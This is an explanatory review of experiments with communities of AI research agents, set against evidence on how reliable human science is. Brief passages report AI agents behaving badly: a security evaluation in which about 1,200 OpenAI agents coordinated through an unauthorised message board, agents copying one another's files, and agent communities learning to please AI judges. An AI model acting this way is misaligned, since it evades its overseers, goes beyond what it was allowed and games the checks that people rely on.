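Station is a closer test of whether agents do better when they choose their own research directions. On average, it recovered at least three times as many of the withheld findings as the centrally directed systems, Codex Multiagent-v2 and AI Scientist-v2.

Each new agent in Station works alone for its first 20 rounds so that it can form its own ideas before reading anyone else's, much like the agents that answer privately to prevent a cascade. A reviewing agent decides which papers enter the shared library. Agents leave after at most 150 rounds, but a successor can inherit an agent's notes and style of research, which helps different approaches survive.

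Du and Chung matched the systems' experiment time but not the number of tokens agents wrote. The table shows both amounts for the task on planning in a box-pushing puzzle, using the most successful version of AI Scientist-v2.

| System | Findings recovered | Output tokens, millions | Experiment time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station, 300 rounds | 75.8% | 7.5–9.0 | 34–57 |
| Station, after 100 rounds | 72.4% | 3.2–3.5 | 11–30 |
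| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1% | 3.3–4.3 | 50–300 |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Claude | 19.2% | 5.6–6.8 | 64–182 |

After 100 rounds, Station had written about as much as Codex Multiagent-v2 and spent less time on experiments, but had recovered far more of the findings. On the task about memory in neural networks, AI Scientist-v2 wrote at least four times as many tokens as Station and recovered between 0 and 11 per cent of the findings, compared with Station's 42 per cent. The token counts leave out what the agents read, which may be a lot in a system with a shared library, but extra writing and extra experiments do not explain Station's lead.

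Most of Station's work also seems to have added little to its score. Its average across the three tasks was 61.2 per cent after 100 rounds and rose by only 1.5 percentage points over the remaining 200. Agents may have spent those rounds on discoveries outside the researchers' list. But when an author of the original planning paper rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings, the author gave 75 per cent of them 1 or 2 out of 5 and thought they concentrated on minor details.

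The Supervisor and the periodic reviews of each agent's direction account for only part of Station's lead. With both removed, Station still recovered three times as many findings on the planning task as the best centrally directed system. Agents in this reduced version stayed with a project for an average of 55.5 rounds instead of 67. They often found signals of planning inside the network but did not test whether changing those signals would change its behaviour. Du and Chung removed the two mechanisms together and ran each version only three times, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

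Freedom from central control may explain the rest of the lead, and the research records offer some support for this. The centrally directed systems chose unsuitable things to measure early on, which held back their later work. Six agents that choose separately are less likely to all make the same bad choice. But a central controller could also assign several independent starts, and Codex Multiagent-v2 was instructed to keep its early lines of research separate. Station's mixture of models may also have helped, and Du and Chung do not attribute the gains to decentralisation. A more informative experiment would keep Station's six agents, tools and budget the same but have a controller choose the agents' topics.

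The agents may also have seen some of the withheld findings during training, since the planning paper appeared in April 2025 and some of the models have training data from after that date. But the rival systems used the same models and recovered little, and the grader required evidence from new experiments.

In two further tasks, Du and Chung asked open questions without a particular paper in mind. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another model through training data that consists only of numbers. The agents found that the trait did not transfer when training could adjust too large a part of the second model. They restored the effect by adjusting only the model's early layers. Du and Chung believe this remedy is new, and it worked for all five animals they tested. They chose these findings after screening everything the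 agents produced in a single run, so the findings show that a community can discover something useful but not how often it does.

### A claim that its own author refuted

Agents on a platform called AITRAP can register claims about how their own community behaves, and others can challenge those claims. The agents work on six problem areas by adding contributions that extend earlier ones. A contribution that extends work from a different area is called a bridge. In October 2026, one participant claimed that most bridges would remain attached to a single family of contributions, as five of the first nine had.

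Lei and Lei (2026), in *How a Prediction Dies*, report that the original claim did not clearly define a bridge or a family, or specify which data would settle it. Other agents challenged it three times, and each challenge led to a more precise version. Under the final terms, the claim's author would count the bridges as soon as a snapshot of the platform contained at least 20. If fewer than half belonged to the family, the author would declare the claim false and give up the stake attached to it.

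In the count on 25 October, only nine of 79 bridges, or 11.4 per cent, belonged to the family. The author declared the claim false, as agreed. The other agents had helped by making the claim precise, rather than by supplying a counterargument as critics usually do. Without that precision, the author could have explained away the bad result.

The final terms also required the counting program to classify the first nine bridges correctly before it judged the rest. The original program failed this check because it compared a shortened identifier with full ones, so it never recognised a member of the family. Without the check, the author would have announced 0 out of 79, and few readers would likely have noticed the mistake because the verdict would have been the same.

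This is a single case, and one of the paper's two authors belongs to the AITRAP project. Lei and Lei also describe the faulty program as their own, so it is unclear how much of the refutation was an agent's work. The claim was a poor test of how the community behaves, because three participants had created 65 of the 79 bridges. A prediction about agents may also fail simply because their rewards change. The platform had changed its rewards on 21 October, and Lei and Lei suspect that this encouraged agents to build bridges from more varied starting points.

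AITRAP's software would not let a claim be labelled as refuted, so the author had to post the refutation separately and mark the claim as "not submitted". A reader who looked only at the claim's status would not learn that it was false. Another sign that agents may make little use of each other's work is that 86.7 per cent of contributions in the snapshot that decided the claim had no descendants, meaning that no later contribution had extended them.

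### More results than people can review

A research community can also consist of agents that all work for one owner. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an experiment by two researchers at Purdue University. They had been struck by the security evaluation in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and they wanted to know what similar agents would do with useful problems. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, along with papers and software but no scientific ideas, and told them to make progress and not stop. A new agent with no memory of the work had to review each result, and agents running on one company's models checked work by agents running on another's.

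Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 possible papers in optimisation, quantum algorithms and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of lab experiments on catalysts. The researchers paid $800 a month for subscriptions, but the same usage would have cost more than $15,000 at the companies' metered prices. In a few drafts, the agents claim to settle published conjectures, but most drafts are modest extensions of earlier work, typical of papers in ordinary journals.

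The agents corrected some serious mistakes. In one project, they announced verified lower bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. An auditing agent then found that the verification program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the program and withdrew the announcement. Only 188 of the earlier bounds passed the repaired check, and a new round of calculations brought the total to 203.

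Before any person had read the work, agents had found every error that the researchers now know of. The researchers checked part of the work and found no major scientific error, but they have not independently reviewed all of it, so they can't tell how many errors the agents missed. At three days for each of the 53 papers and programmes, a full review would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months.

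Checking proofs by computer only reduces this burden. A program can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims. Human review also delays much larger projects. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had taken 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Translating the proof into a formal language and checking it by computer took another 17 hours. Mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report when the Purdue researchers wrote their paper later that month.

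The Purdue experiment did not compare its groups with agents working separately, so it does not show how much the agents gained from reviewing one another's work. But it suggests that a community can put a lot of effort into presenting its results. The researchers estimate, but did not measure, that turning results into papers took more tokens than obtaining them. Five new reviewers read each stage of a draft, and the process continued until they found no major problem. The agents also had to write an introduction, an account of earlier research and a readable explanation, though a result can be correct without any of these. An agent that only needs to use the result might need just the proof or the code.

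## How does exchange among AI agents differ from human science?

The Purdue agents wrote, refereed and revised drafts, as human researchers do. Among people, this process relies on scientists having different training and temperaments, reputations that outlast a project, something to lose from mistakes, and colleagues elsewhere who can repeat their experiments. Agents lack some of these, and how much that matters depends partly on how well human science works when it has them.

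### How reliable is human science?

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, reported the results of repeating 100 studies from leading psychology journals. While 97 per cent of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, only 36 per cent of the replications did. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with much larger samples. Thirteen (62 per cent) replicated, and the effects averaged about half their original size.

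Chance can make a true finding fail to replicate or a false one appear to replicate. If true findings replicate 90 per cent of the time and false ones 5 per cent, a replication rate of 62 per cent means about 67 per cent of the original findings were true.

Researchers can often tell which findings are weak. In four replication projects, they traded in prediction markets on whether each study would replicate. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled the results for 103 studies, about half of which had replicated. Market prices predicted the outcome correctly 73 per cent of the time and a survey of the researchers 71 per cent, so trading added little to asking them.

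The human projects collected new data, which is a much harder test than the alphaXiv agents' recalculations from saved files.

### Do different models have different ideas?

Copies of one model have the same training, so they differ only in their instructions, their memories and the randomness in their output. Even models from different companies often give similar answers to open-ended requests, as Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind*. For example, many models called time a river when asked for a metaphor about it. The researchers compared answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Different models' answers to the same request had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

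Answers to the same request naturally have much in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study, *Artificial Hivemind*, exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity. The team also found a river in 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models. But they object that *Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers for comparison, and they found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

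Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people on standard creativity tests. The models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, even after the researchers controlled for how the answers were structured.

Whether models are becoming more alike depends on what researchers measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that when models suggested unusual uses for objects, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over three years. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 25 measures, including wording, layout and opening phrases. Between 2024 and 2026, models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, but the overall meaning of their answers converged. That convergence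 matters for research, where varied wording doesn't make up for similar ideas.

People can have good ideas that models miss. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, looked for human answers unlike those that models gave, such as grinding up a brick to make dye. In college essays, unusual uses for objects and solutions to a personal problem, these answers were at least as good as other human answers. People's ideas for using a brick also covered a wider range than those of 66 different models. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and none of the tasks was scientific research.

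### When many theories are better than one good one

When several people guess a number, the squared error of their average guess equals the average of their individual squared errors minus the variance of their guesses. So between two crowds whose members are equally accurate, the one with more varied guesses has the more accurate average. For example, suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 90 and 120. Their squared errors average 250 and the variance of their guesses is 225, so their average guess of 105 has a squared error of 25.

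*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 73 human researchers and 25 language models. Both groups predicted which features of academic papers, such as the field or the share of female authors, would be associated with discussions of racial or gender inequality, and wrote theories to explain their predictions. The table shows accuracy on a scale from −1 to 1, where random guessing would score 0.

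| Prediction | Average person | Average model | People pooled | Models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

Pooling improved people's predictions more than the models' in all three rows. The human crowd's lead over the pooled models was statistically significant only in the first row. On a fourth task, pairs of features for gender, both groups were close to chance. The models led on pairs of features for race, so variety can't always make up for weaker individual predictions.

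People's written theories also differed from one another in meaning more than twice as much as the models' theories did. Raters who did not know who had written each theory preferred the models' theories, which were longer and more complicated. But more complicated theories did not predict better. If agents chose theories by such ratings, they could put a lot of effort into making their theories elaborate.

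### The creativity study

In May 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues reported a much larger AI advantage in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*. They compared 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents with 341 from human teams on six problems. Two were social, such as plastic waste, two came from business, and two were imaginary, such as a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry".

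GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in about 100 words to hide differences in style. Five trained human judges then scored all the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing the source of each idea. The creativity measure was the product of the novelty and usefulness scores, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
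| AI teams | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

AI teams were more creative than people by 1.5 standard deviations, almost all of it due to novelty. Most of this lead came from the models themselves rather than from their exchange of ideas. Single agents, which scored between 0.25 and 0.31, achieved roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the best AI teams' lead over people. Discussion may have contributed even less than the remainder, because the researchers compared each model working alone with the best of several team arrangements they had tried for it.

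The human teams were also a modest standard, since their members came mainly from university mailing lists, were not experts in the problems and had up to 12 minutes for each one. The rewriting that removed clues about the source may also have altered the ideas. The judges scored ideas one at a time, which does not show how varied a whole set is. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), for example, AI product ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top tenth, but they were less varied as a set.

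A designer can give agents different temperaments by describing a character for each to play. This did not make GPT-4.1 teams more creative in Hu and colleagues' study, but it strongly affected conclusions in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), where agents assigned different political beliefs analysed the same immigration data. Their estimates reproduced 72 per cent of the ideological gap among 42 human research teams. Assigned characters can therefore create disagreement, but that may only add bias unless the group can find out who is right.

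### Does a community need different kinds of researcher?

Philosophers have debated whether a scientific community benefits from cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how its members think and search. In a 2009 model by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, each point on a map is a way of studying a topic, and its height shows how important the resulting knowledge would be. Two hills rise from a plain, and scientists can see only the points next to their own. "Followers" prefer approaches that have already worked for others, while "mavericks" avoid approaches others have tried. Mavericks explored the hills much more effectively than followers, and adding a few mavericks to a community of followers improved its results.

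Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson replied in 2015 that the model does not show a benefit from diversity. If mavericks search better than followers, a mixed group beats a group of followers because it contains some better searchers, and a group of only mavericks would do better still. They also found a programming error that had made followers perform worse than they should, and showed that avoiding other people's approaches is not always the best strategy. In more complex landscapes, they found reason to doubt that learning from others helps at all.

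Johanna Thoma defended the division of labour with a model in which scientists can move beyond adjacent points. A mix of explorers and scientists who develop existing discoveries can then do best, as long as the scientists are not too inflexible or poorly informed. So variety is useful when it gives the group an approach it lacks, but a designer can't assume that every difference between agents will do this.

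In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested AI models with a procedure that had improved people's estimates. Three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, first answered separately and then tried to reach agreement in a chat of short messages. When they estimated how many discs were in a jar, the average squared error of their agreed estimates was about 16 per cent lower than that of the averages of their first answers. Discussion did not improve the estimates of three copies of the same model.

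But Google's model alone estimated the discs more accurately than the mixed group did. A single model also beat the group at predicting which papers a conference had accepted and at forecasting World Cup results. The best model was Anthropic's for papers and Google's for football, so a mixed group offers some protection when nobody knows which model is best. The comparison matched the number of agents but not the amount of computation they used.

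### Agents agree more easily than people

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared agents with human groups more directly. The human groups had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's initial answer. All the agents ran on one DeepSeek model. Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51 per cent of the human groups ended in complete agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the agent groups in the model's ordinary mode and 96 per cent in its reasoning mode.

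Groups of agents in reasoning mode usually agreed on the right answer to the standard puzzle. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, these groups still almost always agreed, but 74 per cent of them settled on a wrong answer. Reasoning-mode agents also agreed 91 per cent of the time on the standard puzzle when they could not see one another's messages. Much of their agreement therefore came from being copies of the same model, so it is not evidence of a successful discussion.

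The Living Library's *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* summarises experiments in which AI agents playing Democrats and Republicans reached more accurate beliefs through discussion, as people do. But some human disagreement is useful because it keeps a question open, and agents that agree quickly may need a rule that preserves minority answers until someone has tested them.

### Careers and the cost of error

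A scientist's reputation lasts for decades, which should encourage careful work, but the penalty for mistakes is often mild. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found in 2021 that studies which failed to replicate were cited more than those which replicated, and only 12 per cent of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure.

Careers also give people reasons to hide failures and to race for credit under the priority rule. Nearly all the original studies in the psychology project reported a positive result, whereas fewer than a quarter of the alphaXiv agents' studies supported their main hypothesis. The comparison is rough, because journals had selected the psychology papers and the agents' community gave equal credit to negative results. But it suggests that agents without careers can publish failures readily if the rules allow it.

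A designer could give an agent a lasting name, a public record and a budget that shrinks when the agent is wrong. These would influence the agent's work only if training or software made it respond to them. Its owner may be the only one who can lose money. Penalizing the owner encourages better agents, but it also gives the owner a reason to hide the agents' mistakes.

Li and colleagues found that models revised their theories 42 per cent more than people did after seeing the results. But people made bigger changes when their predictions had been worse, while the models' revisions were not clearly related to their errors. An agent that revises a good theory as much as a bad one may waste effort and discard correct ideas.

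### Merton's norms

In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought governed science. Both people and agents can fall short of them:

| Norm | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Findings belong to everyone | Scientists in a race may delay releasing data | Software can publish every result, but competing agents may conceal facts |
| The author's identity should not affect the verdict | Well-known authors receive kinder reviews | Software can hide names, but AI reviewers may respond to style |
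| Knowledge comes before private gain | Careers and grants depend on results | Agents have no careers, but their owners and training rewards may favour certain results |
| Everyone examines claims critically | Researchers seldom repeat others' studies | Checks are cheap, but the checkers may share mistakes |

The bias towards well-known authors can be large. In a 2022 experiment by Jürgen Huber and colleagues, reviewers read the same finance paper under different names. 65 per cent recommended rejection when they saw only the name of a little-known author, compared with 23 per cent when they saw only the name of his co-author, a Nobel laureate. A system for agents could easily remove names from every paper, but readers would lose the useful information in an author's record.

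Science may also benefit when scientists break Merton's norms. In 1974, Ian Mitroff reported on his interviews with 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks. Many thought strong commitment to one's own theory was valuable because it kept people working on ideas that others had dismissed. A controller of AI agents could get the same benefit by assigning some of them to unpopular ideas.

### Experiment and independent replication

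Agents can run experiments themselves when the experiments take place on a computer. Otherwise, they mostly rely on people to collect data or do laboratory work, so they can produce theories much faster than anyone can test them. Even when data are available, they may support several conclusions.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of stock market data and asked them to test six hypotheses. They adapted the design from a human study in which 343 researchers in 164 teams did the equivalent of about 27 years of work. The agents took 25 hours and cost $1,558.

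The agents disagreed too, often because of a single choice, such as whether to measure trading volume in shares or dollars. The middle half of their estimates of how fast volume was growing covered a range of 10.7 percentage points a year. Among agents that chose the same measure, this range was at most 0.25 points. Overall, the agents tried fewer kinds of analysis than the human teams.

Written reviews by other agents hardly reduced disagreement among the agents. Most of it disappeared after each agent read the five highest-rated reports, largely because agents copied what they had read. Someone who saw only the final answers might have taken this agreement for scientific progress. In trial runs without strict separation, agents had also found and copied one another's files, so they had to be kept apart to work independently.

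Gao and Xiao then used agents in a more promising way. For each of ten published papers, one agent listed reasonable alternative analyses, another rejected invalid ones, a third ran the rest and a fourth checked the work. The agents reproduced every paper's original estimates, but in two papers the main conclusion held up in none of the analyses they considered valid. A conclusion held up if the effect kept its direction and was statistically significant. Each paper took hours and cost tens of dollars. The results depend on an AI agent's judgment of which analyses are valid, and a human specialist might judge differently.

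Human replication is far slower than replication by AI agents. A project in cancer biology planned to repeat 193 experiments and had completed 50 after eight years. But a separate laboratory has its own equipment, habits and staff, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake in the original experiment.

A successful replication is stronger evidence when the replicator is independent, as an invented example shows. Suppose a finding has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and a replication succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it is true and 5 per cent if it is false. A successful replication raises the chance that the finding is true to 95 per cent. If the replicator is instead a copy of the original agent, and repeats the original mistake half the time when the finding is false, success raises the chance to only 63 per cent.

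### Can a faster redesign make up for less independence?

The best argument for AI communities is that people can change them quickly and measure the effects. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) points out that agents allow controlled experiments on the research process that are not possible in human studies. A researcher can run a community, change one rule and run it again with the same agents. Du and Chung did this when they removed Station's Supervisor.

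Human science can improve too, but more slowly. In 2013, the journal *Cortex* introduced Registered Reports, a format in which some studies are accepted before anyone knows their results. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44 per cent of Registered Reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary papers. This suggests that the format greatly reduces the pressure to find positive results, but after eight years most journals still did not use it. The owner of a community of AI agents could impose this format on all of them in a day.

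However, the owner must also know whether a new rule works. If the owner keeps the rules that earn the best ratings from AI judges, the community may learn to please the judges, as El and Zou's models learned to please their audience. A bad rule would also affect every agent at once, whereas if one journal adopts a bad policy, other journals can still show that it was a mistake.

The objection is more serious when the same company supplies the agents that do the research, review it and replicate it. The agents may share a mistake that none of them can detect, and the company can decide which questions they ask and which results they publish. Having different companies own the agents would make it harder for one company to suppress a result, but models from different companies still share many mistakes.

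Software tests and laboratory results can expose some of those mistakes, no matter how many agents share them. Agents have no such check when they decide which question is important or which analysis is reasonable, and for those decisions copies of one model are a poor substitute for people who disagree.
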